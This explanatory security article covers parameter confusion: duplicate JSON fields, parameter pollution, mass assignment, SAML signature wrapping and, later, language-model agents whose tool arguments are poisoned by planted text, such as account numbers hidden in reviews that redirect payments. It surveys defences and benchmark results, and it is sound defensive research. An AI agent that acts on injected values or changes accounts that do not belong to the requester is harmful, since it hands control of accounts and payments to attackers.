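Sending only to a stored address shuts out customers who can no longer read any mailbox on their account, perhaps because they used an address from a former job. GitLab's *Lost Email Account*, a procedure for support staff handling these cases, notes that the customer has probably written from an address that isn't on the account, and warns staff not to share any account information that isn't already public. A code sent to the new address would show only that the customer can read email there. To restore access safely,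 staff need evidence tied to the account in some other way, such as a recovery code the owner saved earlier.

Instagram's assistant was meant for people who couldn't get into their accounts, some of whom had presumably lost their old mailboxes too. Meta plans to check requests against existing account information. This should stop strangers from directing a link to a new address, but it will also turn away owners who no longer have their old mailboxes unless Meta offers them another form of proof.

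A stored address can also belong to someone who shouldn't control the account. In Sackett's *Only send password reset emails to primary address on account*, a staff member at Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, pointed out that its reset emails went to every address on an account. If one was a work address, an organisation could request a reset and take over an employee's personal account. The proposed solution was to send reset emails only to the primary address. GitLab's repaired code still allows a reset through any confirmed address. This helps people who have lost access to their main mailbox, but it also lets anyone who controls one of those addresses take over the account. A service that allows this should tell customers about the risk when they add an address.

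## How a check and a tool read different targets from one request

In the GitHub and Django password resets, one email address led to two mailboxes, even though nobody altered the request in transit. The same can happen with a username, account number or file path.

### Two fields that name the target

In Maya's failing call, the two fields were a username and an account number. In a web service, one may be in the web address and the other in the body of the request, much as in the Cerebrate flaw:

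```
PUT /accounts/4471
{"account_id": 4472, "new_email": "maya@new.example"}
```

Developers often write access rules against the address, because a gateway can read it without opening the body. The code that saves the record may copy everything from the body. Here the check would apply to Maya's account, but the save would change Omar's. *Automated Discovery of Parameter Pollution Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Balduzzi, Torrano Gimenez and colleagues, 2011) recommends that an application accept each parameter only from the place where it should arrive, so that a value in the address can't override one in the body, or vice versa.

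The two fields needn't be identifiers. HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's basic protocol that almost every server still supports, has two ways to state where the body of a request ends. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a request uses both and two servers follow different ones. A filtering server at the front reads one harmless request, while the server behind it reads two. The second may be for an administrative page that the filter would have blocked.

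The simplest repair is to delete one of the fields. A function `change_email(account_id, new_email)` needs no username, because the session already identifies the caller. If an interface has to keep both fields, the code should look up the record for each and refuse the request if the records differ.

### Repeated fields

A request can also contain the same field twice. Tool calls and many web requests use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, and a sender can write one name more than once:

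```json
{"user": "maya", "user": "omar", "new_email": "maya@new.example"}
```

A parser is code that turns such text into values a program can use. If the check's parser keeps the first "user" and the tool's parser keeps the last, the check approves a change to Maya's account but the tool changes Omar's. Neither parser violates the JSON standard, which recommends unique names but calls the behaviour of software that receives duplicates "unpredictable". Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* surveyed 49 parsers and found seven that keep the first copy, although keeping the last is more common.

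The survey's example is a shop whose cart service checks each order and then forwards the original text to a payment service. A customer orders five items at $100 and gives two quantities, -1 and 1, for an item at $200. The cart service keeps the last copy, finds a valid quantity of 1 and prepares goods worth $700. The payment service keeps the first copy, multiplies $200 by -1 and charges $300. The cart service validated the order against a schema, but a schema validator checks the parsed order, which has only one quantity left for the $200 item. Forwarding a new copy generated from the parsed order would have prevented the mismatch here, although a few libraries write both quantities back out.

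Researchers who test parsers for disagreements often find them. Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, found exploitable differences in 59.7% of the parser pairs they tested. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, fed 22 inputs with repeated or disguised field names to parsers that agent software uses, and 43 of 55 pairs read at least one input differently. A system is vulnerable only if its check and its tool use a pair that disagrees and the decision depends on the disputed field, so these figures don't measure how many systems are vulnerable. Ordinary inputs produced no disagreement in any pair, so a developer who tests only with well-formed requests will never see the problem. In the CouchDB database, two parsers resolved a repeated field differently, which let users make themselves administrators.

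Web addresses have the same weakness. The part after the question mark is a list of parameters, and Balduzzi and colleagues recorded what five common set-ups did with a repeated one. For `?account=4471&account=4472`, their results would be:

| Technology | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| PHP on Apache | 4472 |
| JSP on Tomcat | 4471 |
| Perl on Apache | 4471 |
| ASP on IIS | 4471,4472 as one piece of text |
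| Python on Apache | a list of both |

Balduzzi and colleagues then scanned 5,016 popular websites. When a request repeated a parameter, about 45% of the sites consistently used the last value and 19% the first, while 25% were inconsistent from page to page, usually because the site mixed several technologies. The researchers stress that inconsistency alone is not a vulnerability. They mainly studied HTTP parameter pollution, in which an attacker hides an extra parameter inside the value of an existing one and the site copies it into the links it generates. About 30% of the sites had a page that allowed this, and the researchers confirmed that 14% were exploitable. On one Italian shopping site, the page could show the picture and description of one product while the customer was buying another.

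Those counts are old and cover only attacks in which a victim follows a prepared link. The scanner couldn't test whether a server's check and action used different targets. One confirmed case of this occurred at Blogger, a blogging service. According to *OTG-INPVAL-004*, an entry in OWASP's testing guide, the security check read the first copy of a blog's identifier and the action used the second, so a user could take over somebody else's blog.

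The fix is to reject any request that repeats a field used to select a target. In JSON, a stricter parser can often do this. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (Trail of Bits, 2025) shows that the Go programming language's original JSON parser keeps the last duplicate, while the second version rejects duplicates. Web forms need more care because a group of tick boxes legitimately sends the same name several times. There, the rule has to apply only to fields that should have a single value, such as the account number.

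### Values that change form

Software often normalises a value before using it, for example by converting capitals to lowercase or decoding special characters. If the check and the tool do this differently, the same text can lead to two records, as with the lookalike addresses in the password resets. Suppose the shop has customers called "maya" and "Maya". Given "Maya", a check that ignores case could find the first account and a case-sensitive tool could find the second.

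Field names can cause the same confusion. Go's original parser ignores capitalisation in field names, so it treats `Reservation_ID` and `reservation_id` as two copies of one field, while a stricter parser treats the first as an unknown field. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used this difference in a simulated airline, where they assumed an attacker controlled the gateway that sent the ambiguous call. The guard and the tool received identical text, but the guard approved and logged the cancellation of the user's own reservation, while the tool cancelled another customer's and refunded $1,203.

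In the file path `/files/maya/../omar/invoice.pdf`, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads to Omar's invoice. A check that looks only at the beginning of the path would treat the file as Maya's. Web addresses can be harder to interpret, because a server between the user and the application may lack the application's rules for reading them. Topcuoglu and colleagues describe a cache (a server that stores copies of public files) that mistakes an address for a picture's because the address contains an encoded question mark. The application decodes the question mark and returns the customer's account page, which the cache then stores where anyone can fetch it.

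The same text can even refer to different accounts at different times. Suppose Maya lets her brother manage her account, then closes it, and the shop gives the username "maya" to a new customer with account 5120. If the check uses a saved list on which "maya" still means her old account, 4471, it approves the brother's next request, but the tool's fresh search finds 5120. Using permanent account numbers that the shop never reissues prevents this. It also prevents the shop from recording the brother's permission under the username alone, which would give him access to the new customer's account. The check and the tool would then both use 5120, so the error would be a wrong permission, not parameter confusion.

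In the other cases, the code should decode and normalise the value first, check the result, and give that same result to the tool. A check on the undecoded text is unreliable. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a filter that searched this text for a forbidden file name, it missed the name because one letter was written as a numeric code. The tool then decoded the name and created the file. Every JSON parser they tested decoded the letter in the same way, so a stricter parser would have made no difference. A system can go further by resolving the name once and passing on the record it finds.

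### Extra fields that override a default

Some requests are safe only if the sender leaves a field out. The shop could write a version of `change_email` that edits the caller's own account unless the request contains an account number. A check written for the usual case might verify only that the caller is logged in and may edit her own details. If the request contained a number, that check would still approve it, and the tool would then edit whichever account the number identifies.

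The best-known case took place at GitHub on 4 March 2012. Programmers upload code to GitHub using a pair of keys, and GitHub stores the public key with the account it belongs to. According to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012), at 8:49 that morning a user exploited the form for updating a key and added his own public key to the organisation behind Rails, a popular web framework. He then uploaded a file to the Rails project to demonstrate the flaw. GitHub released a fix at 9:53 and found that he had compromised three accounts, two of them apparently as tests.

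GitHub's explanation was that it had failed to check incoming form parameters properly, a problem known as mass assignment. The vulnerability record in Exploit Intel's *CVE 2012 2055* identifies the field as the key's `user_id`, which determines its owner. Nixey (2012), in *How Homakov hacked GitHub*, guessed at the code, which in simplified form would be:

```
key = find_key(submitted.id)
key.update(submitted)          # copies every submitted field
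```

The user, Egor Homakov, submitted an update to his own key that listed another person's number as the owner. If GitHub's code resembled this sketch, he was entitled to edit the key, but the update gave it access to an account he had no right to enter. He had reported the general weakness to the Rails project a few days earlier. GitHub suspended him for exploiting it on the site without first warning the company, then concluded in *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) that he had no malicious intent.

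Nixey compares two fixes. Developers can list the fields that a form must not change, but then they have to remember every dangerous one, including those they add later. Listing the fields that a form may change is safer, because the software ignores new fields until a developer permits them. He wanted Rails to make this the default, but warned that turning it on in an existing application would make some features fail silently.

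Tool servers have a similar default today. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the definitions of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers, and every one accepted fields that it didn't declare. In one of their tests, the guard checked only the declared fields, and a forwarding layer passed an undeclared one to the tool, which put it in a command and ran it. The official MCP libraries they examined drop such fields, so this attack needed a forwarding layer that kept them. For 558 of 4,693 distinct definitions, components also produced different arguments or verdicts, nearly always because some fill in default values for omitted fields and others don't. The check therefore has to run after the defaults are filled in.

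### Signature wrapping in SAML

Researchers have studied this kind of mismatch most closely in SAML, a format that lets people use one login for many websites. When Maya opens her employer's expenses site, the employer's login service sends a document through her browser to the site, containing an assertion that she is Maya. The service signs the assertion cryptographically so that she can't change the name in it. The site must verify the signature and then read the name, usually with different code for each.

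The signature refers to the signed part of the document by an identifier, and that part can be in various places. In a signature wrapping attack, an attacker keeps a genuine signed assertion in the document and adds a second, unsigned one naming another person. The verifying code approves the genuine assertion, but the login code reads the forged one. SAML establishes who the caller is, so the definition of parameter confusion has to be broadened again, with c(q) as the identity the site verified and e(q) as the identity it logs in.

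In *On Breaking SAML* (2012), Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues examined 14 SAML products and libraries over 18 months. They worked out the possible arrangements of the genuine assertion, the forged one and the signature, and tried them on each system. Eleven were vulnerable, including Salesforce and an IBM security appliance. The attacker needed only one signed assertion, even if it had expired or was about the attacker. Microsoft's SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp resisted every test. The developers received reports of all the flaws at the time, so the count describes the software as it was in 2012.

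Somorovsky and colleagues traced the problem to what the verifier passes to the login code. The verifier typically returns only yes or no, so the login code has to find the assertion again. Signing the whole document didn't reliably help. OpenSAML, a widely used library, compared the identifier of the verified assertion with that of the assertion it was about to read, and it rejected documents with duplicate identifiers. But a bug in an underlying library let duplicates through in certain places, so the identifiers matched even though the assertions were different.

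SimpleSAMLphp avoided the problem by taking each assertion out of the document, verifying it separately and reading names only from the verified copies. Somorovsky and colleagues recommend a general form of this, called "see what is signed", in which the verifier passes on only the parts the signature covers.

The same fault reappeared in ruby-saml, a library for sites written in Ruby. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how the company invited outside researchers to examine the library in 2024, when it was considering adopting it. One of them and a GitHub employee both noticed that the library used two different parsers within a single signature check. In this check, the site first computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the assertion and compares it with a hash recorded in the document. It then verifies the signature on the block that contains the recorded hash. Because the two parsers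 could find different elements in the same document, the first step could succeed with a forged assertion and its matching hash, while the second succeeded with a genuine block that contained another hash. Anyone with one valid signature from the organisation's login service could log in as any of its users.

GitHub reported two such flaws in November 2024, and the maintainer released fixes on 12 March 2025. OSV's *CVE 2025 25291* lists the fixed versions as 1.12.4 and 1.18.0. The developers considered removing one of the parsers but kept both, because removing one would have broken software that relied on the library. GitHub points out that using two parsers would have been safe in this case if the code had taken the recorded hash from the block whose signature it verified.

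The compromise soon failed in the older branch. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* describes a complete bypass of version 1.12.4, which rejected the documents used in PortSwigger's earlier attack but still relied on two parsers. The new attack also depended on a conversion step that returned empty text when it failed, instead of stopping the login.

### The cost of rejecting ambiguous input

Rejecting any input that two programs might read differently is attractive because a developer can do it in one place. Bishop Fox advises parser developers to treat duplicate names as a fatal error. Slides for the IETF's *I-JSON*, a proposal for a stricter form of JSON, reported that groups designing cryptographic protocols were already adding their own bans on duplicate names for security reasons.

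Rejecting duplicates hurts honest senders whose software has always worked. Bishop Fox suspects that the JSON standard left the handling of duplicate fields open to avoid breaking older parsers, and it found developers who deliberately wrote a field twice, using the first copy as a comment. After the 2012 study, Salesforce first tried rejecting documents with more than one assertion. The SAML standard allows several, so in principle this fix rejected legitimate documents, and the researchers later bypassed it by hiding the second assertion elsewhere.

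Vendors of firewalls that filter web requests must choose between strict and lenient parsing. *WAFFLED* (2025), a study of how requests bypass these firewalls, does not blame vendors for lenient parsing, since their customers may depend on it. But the study's own tool, which enforces the published standards, could prevent all the bypasses in the study with little loss of usability.

A strict check also has to look for the right differences. In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, validating calls against the tool's schema stopped none of the attacks. Comparing the results of two parsers caught repeated fields but missed the file name with the encoded letter. The only defence that stopped all the attacks was to parse each call once, keep only the approved fields and have the tool run that result. It also blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls, but those came from current models using four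 simple tools, so they are little evidence of whether it would block calls from old client software.

Topcuoglu and colleagues propose a way to refuse fewer requests. Each server on the path attaches a protected record of how it read the request's address and length, and later servers close the connection if their own reading differs. An odd request can still go through if the servers all read it the same way. The scheme works even when some servers on the path don't take part, but those servers' readings go unchecked.

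Rejecting requests that give more than one value for a field that selects the target is usually worth the risk of breaking existing clients. A customer changing one email address has no reason to send two account numbers, and a new tool has few existing clients. An established service can log the requests it would reject before enforcing the rule, to see whether any legitimate software depends on them.

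## When a language model fills in the target

In the failing call, the model put Omar's account number, 4472, where Maya's should have been. The tool call would look the same wherever the model got that number. Maya may have typed it, or a tool may have returned it in a list of recent orders. Someone may have planted it in a product review with an instruction to use it. Or the model may have searched for Maya by her surname, which Omar shares, and picked his account by mistake.

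In an ordinary web application, a programmer decides in advance where the account number comes from, such as the page the customer has open. In an agent, the model makes that choice on every call and may base it on anything it has read, so a developer can't tell from the code where the executed identifier will come from.

### Two customers with the same name

Models can choose the wrong target without any attacker. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models with six methods of using tools on 60 office tasks written to have easily confused targets, such as a request to "email Alex about the launch" when there is more than one Alex. No run used the wrong tool, but the methods that acted directly chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. Methods that had to settle the target first made no such mistakes, though they finished fewer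 tasks directly because they stopped when the request was ambiguous. The tasks were deliberately confusing, so the figures don't estimate how often agents make this mistake in everyday work.

The search tool strongly affects whether an agent notices the ambiguity. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 tasks, such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. They varied how many reservations matched the name and how much of this the search revealed. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking, for 36 earlier models and three of the newest as of October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

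| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models handled the problem well when the results showed any sign of it. When the search reported two matches, they always opened the second record and then held back. When it returned one record and no warning, they went ahead about as often as they did when only one match existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between the two situations, it must act equally often in both before it asks its first question, so a better model can't make up for a search tool that hides the second match.

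They also added a second customer to a standard retail test, with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned this other customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A revised lookup asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. When the customer was truthful and knew the street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had with only one customer of that name. Because a street address is not a secret, this lookup helps an honest caller reach the right record but doesn't prove that the caller is entitled to it.

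*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends applying the user's access rules before presenting any matching records. If one permitted record remains, the system can accept it. If several remain, it asks the user to choose, and if none remain, it stops. A search on Maya's behalf would then never offer the model Omar's account. The model could still confuse two accounts that both belong to Maya, which would be inconvenient but would not be parameter confusion.

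### Permission to use a tool and permission to use these values

Giving the shop's agent access to `change_email` is a separate decision from letting it run that function on account 4472 for Maya. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, David Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, calls the first decision capability gating and the second per-call authorisation. He audited the public source code of three products to see whether they perform per-call authorisation by default: LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which are common libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service.

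LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit all restrict which tools an agent can use, but none has a default check that refuses a call because of its particular values. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit limits the available actions and relies on the permissions of the developer's access key, but within those limits it forwards the customer, amount and other payment details the model supplies.

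To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and gave it a fixed tool call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. He did not test any live service or examine the private code behind Stripe's remote tool server, and he describes his findings as gaps in the defaults rather than vulnerabilities in the products. That seems fair, because a general-purpose library has no record that account 4471 belongs to Maya, so the shop's developer has to supply the rule. But the developer may see a list of permitted tools and a schema and assume that the library handles authorisation.

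His remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call after the model has written it and before the tool runs:

1. It refuses any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list.
2. It compares each restricted argument with a fixed list of permitted values, such as the merchant's one verified payout account.
3. For payments and refunds, it requires an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Where the policy demands one, it requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
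5. It allows the call only if every check passes, and treats any error as a refusal.

No language model takes part in the decision. The operator must also write the policy from data that no model has produced or can change, because text that corrupted the call could otherwise corrupt the list of permitted values too.

ScopeGate refused the call that LangChain had run. It also refused all 48 bypass attempts in a fixed set, which included lookalike characters, values of the wrong type, misspelt tool names and strange amounts. This set had earlier exposed a mistake in a prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment because the comparison with the maximum didn't catch it. In a further test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and had 40 turns to find a way through. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. The other 11 turns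 produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. In a separate test of legitimate use, ScopeGate allowed all ten calls.

These results show that ScopeGate reliably enforces its fixed list of permitted accounts, but an account on that list may not belong to the caller. If the shop listed every customer's account, 4472 would be on the list and Maya's failing call would pass. ScopeGate's published algorithm receives session information but uses only the idempotency key from it. None of the kinds of bypass attempt that Mellafe Zuvic lists involves a permitted account belonging to another customer.

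A fixed list is enough for a merchant with a single payout account, as in his demonstration. The shop would need a separate list for each caller, built from its ownership records when the conversation starts, so that Maya's list contains only 4471. The list would then act as an ownership check, though it could go out of date if the account changed owners during the conversation.

### Parameter poisoning

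For some arguments, nobody can write the list in advance. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a webpage and email the summary to their boss. The webpage has to influence the body of the email but should not influence who receives it. A rule that makes one decision for the whole call must either block this ordinary request or let a hostile page redirect the email. Several research groups have therefore tried to control where each argument's value may come from.

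In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study parameter poisoning, their term for attacks that change only a value in the user's intended action. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a known supplier, and an attacker plants a different account number in a message the agent reads. The agent still makes one payment with the expected tool, so a defence that checks for unexpected actions may miss the attack.

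Their defence, AuthorityFlow, works in three stages:

1. It divides the available information into pieces, such as a bank's own payee record and a free-text note from a stranger. From the user's request and the tool descriptions, it decides which pieces may settle which facts, and fixes these decisions before it examines the call.
2. For each important argument, it traces the facts behind the value and the evidence for each fact.
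3. It checks that the evidence supports the value and that its source had permission to settle that fact. If either check fails, it blocks the call.

The permissions depend on the task. A hotel review may reasonably help the agent choose a hotel, but it shouldn't determine the account that receives the payment.

To test AuthorityFlow, the researchers built FactAuthBench from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. It contains 144 pairs of runs in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Both runs in a pair have the same user task, but only one includes text from an attacker. An attack succeeds if the value the attacker wanted appears in a call the agent carries out.

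The main comparison used Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o as agents. It included CaMeL, an earlier defence. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, a second model reads the untrusted material, and a special interpreter tracks each value's origin and enforces rules on its use. The comparison also included DRIFT, which plans a sequence of calls with constraints on their arguments, then checks for departures from the plan.

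| Defence | Qwen: clean tasks completed | Qwen: attack success | GPT-4o: clean tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 93.06% | 81.94% | 57.64% |
| DRIFT | 86.11% | 39.58% | 79.86% | 37.50% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 9.03% | 73.61% | 5.56% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 0.69% | 39.58% | 2.08% |

With no defence, 134 of the 144 attacks on Qwen succeeded, compared with 13 against AuthorityFlow and one against CaMeL. Qwen completed 130 of the 144 clean tasks with no defence, 119 with AuthorityFlow and 63 with CaMeL. Switching from AuthorityFlow to CaMeL would therefore stop 12 more attacks out of every 144, but 56 more clean tasks out of every 144 would fail.

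Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. If one request in a hundred is attacked, CaMeL is the better choice only when a successful attack does more than about 460 times as much harm as completing an ordinary task does good. A fraudulent bank transfer could easily pass that threshold, but a wrong calendar entry probably wouldn't. The threshold is lower if a person can finish the tasks the agent fails. A 9% success rate is also more worrying if an attacker can keep trying.

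Stopping an attack also doesn't complete the user's task. Under attack, Qwen with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of its tasks. Adding a step that proposes a corrected value and checks it again raised the completion rate to 58.33% without letting more attacks through.

Both parts of the final check contributed to the result. Removing the check on sources raised attack success from 9.03% to 62.50%. Keeping that check but dropping the test of whether the evidence supported the value raised attack success to 28.47%. AuthorityFlow uses a language model to make these judgements, and its protection varies with the model. With Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier instead of Qwen, 24.31% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 62.50% of clean tasks.

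Fan and colleagues' work suggests that labelling values is harder than enforcing rules about them. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. When they supplied the correct origin of every value, PACT blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task in their diagnostic tests. When PACT inferred the labels itself in AgentDojo, it still blocked every attack with the three strongest of five models, but completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, which was 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. On 20 real MCP tools, its automatic method identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time.

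### Choosing which source may supply a value

A source rule has to come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a language model write the rules from the user's request and trusted tool descriptions before the agent reads anything else. Each argument gets one of three rules: its exact value must come from the request or a trusted record, it must come from the result of a named tool, or the agent may choose it freely. The last rule applies only to arguments that can't redirect the action. If a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the recipient must come from that bill, not from an account number in a stranger's message.

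Ordinary code then compares every call with these rules. It also limits how many times the agent may use each permission, so an attacker can't repeat an approved payment. If the agent needs a step that the plan left out, a separate model decides whether to add a permission for it, and the code then checks the new call.

With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero, while the share of clean tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as with no defence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. Much of the protection comes from the checks on argument values. In separate tests on Llama-3.3-70B, attack success was 45.4% with no defence, 5.1% with ToolFence, and 24.0% when Li and colleagues removed those checks from ToolFence. ToolFence was weaker against attacks spread over many steps, which still succeeded 29.4% of the time on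 Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. An attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job by scattering instructions across several records.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that also plans from the request and the list of tools alone. AuthGraph builds two graphs of linked steps. One shows the calls the task should need and the tools that may supply each important value, and the other records what the agent did. AuthGraph then looks for differences between them.

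In AuthGraph's example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has planted a fake flight code in a hotel listing. The agent tries to book that code with the right tool, but the plan accepts flight codes only from the flight search. AuthGraph doesn't find the code in the flight search results, so it blocks the booking. If a simple text search fails, a language model reviews the value. Unlike ToolFence's routine check, AuthGraph's check can therefore depend on a model reading text that an attacker may have written.

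On GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success in AgentDojo from 40% to 1% and completion of clean tasks from 79% to 76%. In AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and clean completion from 53% to 51%. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Removing AuthGraph's check on argument sources raised attack success in AgentDojo from 1% to 18%.

The application's developers can also write the rules themselves. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) offers a language for this. Suppose an agent must send the public part of a report to Alice, whose address it doesn't yet know. The developer creates an empty slot for the address and specifies the one directory lookup that may fill it. Agenra compares the recipient of each email with the address in the slot. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra closes the slot for the rest of the task instead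 of choosing between the two addresses.

Agenra can also limit the agent to one attempt at sending the email, but limits like this make a policy easy to break when developers edit it. Suppose a policy's first permission allows one deletion of file B and its second allows one deletion of file A. A developer widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B. Agenra therefore checks proposed policy changes using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that kept existing sequences of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one.

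The trials with live agents provide less evidence about wrong targets. Shivakumar and colleagues planted text meant to make agents send the confidential report instead of its public part. Without a guard, one model did so in 15 of 20 runs and another in one of 20. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, as did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. Under attack, the agents completed only 5 and 10 of their 20 tasks, whether they used Agenra or no guard, so Agenra didn't cause the failures.

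In other trials, on GitHub tasks with the newer Claude models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, no attack succeeded even without a guard. These trials were small and did not focus on poisoned arguments, so they don't show that newer models are safe from such attacks. But they are a reason to be cautious about applying the 93.06% attack success rate from FactAuthBench to current models, because GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-27B are much less capable than the strongest ones.

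All these systems also have to handle values that pass through several tools. An agent might copy an account number from a hostile review into a note and later read it back from the user's own notes. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes that a value should keep its original source however many times it reappears. The value becomes acceptable only if the user's request or an existing authorisation independently supports it. PACT has a similar rule that a combination of values is only as trustworthy as the least trusted value in it.

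### When an approved source supplies the wrong account

Suppose the shop requires account numbers to come from its customer directory, and the directory wrongly lists 4472 as Maya's. The model copies the number exactly, which satisfies the source rule. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory can return the wrong address even when Agenra applies its rule correctly. AuthGraph has the same limit, since it would accept a false code from the flight search's own results.

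Wang, Li and Tian argue that some of these cases are not failures of authorisation. In one, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a software project using the contact details in a file, but an attacker has replaced the address in it. They reason that the user chose to trust the file, so the agent did what the user had authorised. They left two such cases, from a sample of 60, out of their results.

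Their argument is reasonable for an invitation, because the project's owner may invite anyone and no access rule treats Alice's address differently from the attacker's. It doesn't apply to the shop, because Maya has no right to edit account 4472 and trusting a faulty directory doesn't give her one. The shop can stop the change by checking who owns 4472, provided it reads the owner from the account's own record and not from the same directory.

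A wrong value can also come from the user's request. In one test of ToolFence's rules, the full set let through only five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the request gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's "new landlord". Because the number was in the request, it passed the source rule. Li and colleagues regard this as a limit of any rule based on origin, because such a rule can't distinguish an account that the user meant to name from one that an attacker persuaded the user to name.

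This limit is more serious for a public support agent. AuthorityFlow, ToolFence and AuthGraph assume that the attacker can't alter the user's request. That assumption suits an office assistant that reads a stranger's email for its owner, but the shop can't assume that its customers are honest. If Maya deliberately asks to change account 4472, the number comes from the person the agent is serving, so a rule that allows any value from the user's request will accept it. The people who took over Instagram accounts likewise supplied the username and the new email address themselves.

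An ownership check would stop Maya's request, but it would not stop the kettle review from causing a stranger's email address to be put on her own account. The shop therefore needs both an ownership check on `account_id` and a source rule on `new_email`, which arrive in the same call.

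## Identity and target lost between gateway, tool server and database

An ownership check must compare who is asking with who owns the record about to change. If the shop runs everything in one program, that program can find both facts, but if the shop puts a gateway in front of the tool server and a separate database behind the tool server, the facts can end up in different components.

Suppose the shop does this, and Maya's agent again sends the failing call, with "maya" as the username and Omar's account number, 4472. The gateway verifies Maya's access token but doesn't pass it on. Each component then has this information:

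| Component | Caller | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent application | Maya, from her session | The text "maya" and the number 4472 |
| Gateway | Maya, from her access token | The same two values, as arguments |
| Tool server | The gateway | Account 4472, after looking it up |
| Database | The tool server, from its database login | The row for account 4472, including its owner, Omar |

The gateway has the caller's identity and the database has the owner's, but neither has both. Surapani and colleagues point out that four parties in an agent system may be distinct: the one that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. Here they are the model, Maya, the tool server and the database.

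A gateway's decision depends on an argument only if a rule mentions it. The refund rule in AWS's *Policy Overview*, for example, checks the caller's username and the amount but not the order number, so it would allow the same refund on any order. Account 4472 could pass in the same way, because it is a number of the right type and nothing in the query contradicts it.

Maya's identity can be lost at the next step. Gurnani's *Multi-User MCP in Production* describes the Envoy AI Gateway, which creates a new web request for every call to a tool server. The gateway leaves out the client's headers, which usually carry credentials, unless the operator lists them for that server. This default is sensible because it keeps a public weather service from receiving somebody's Jira token. But if the operator forgets to list the headers for a server that needs them, the call arrives without the user's identity.

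Even a tool server that has Maya's identity usually logs in to the database with its own credentials. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that systems behind an MCP server authorise requests based only on the server's identity.

### A measurement of 6,137 MCP servers

Huang and colleagues studied what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server obtains permission during one person's legitimate use and then applies it to calls from anyone else who can reach the server. For example, they found a Slack server that logs in once, at start-up, with a powerful token. Any program that can call its tools can then read and post messages, and Slack can't distinguish those calls from the owner's.

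Their detector, MCPAuthChecker, works mainly on source code:

1. It finds the point where an incoming tool call starts to run code. Developers register tools in many ways, so the detector recognises seven patterns.
2. It follows each path from that point to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service. It looks for an authorisation check on the way and records whether the check runs once or on every call, and whether it depends on the caller.
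3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the detector starts the server and calls the tool. If the operation succeeds without an authorisation error, the detector concludes that the server's existing permission was enough.

The researchers applied it to 6,137 public projects in Python and JavaScript, and it flagged 2,846 of them, or 46.4%. These fall into three classes:

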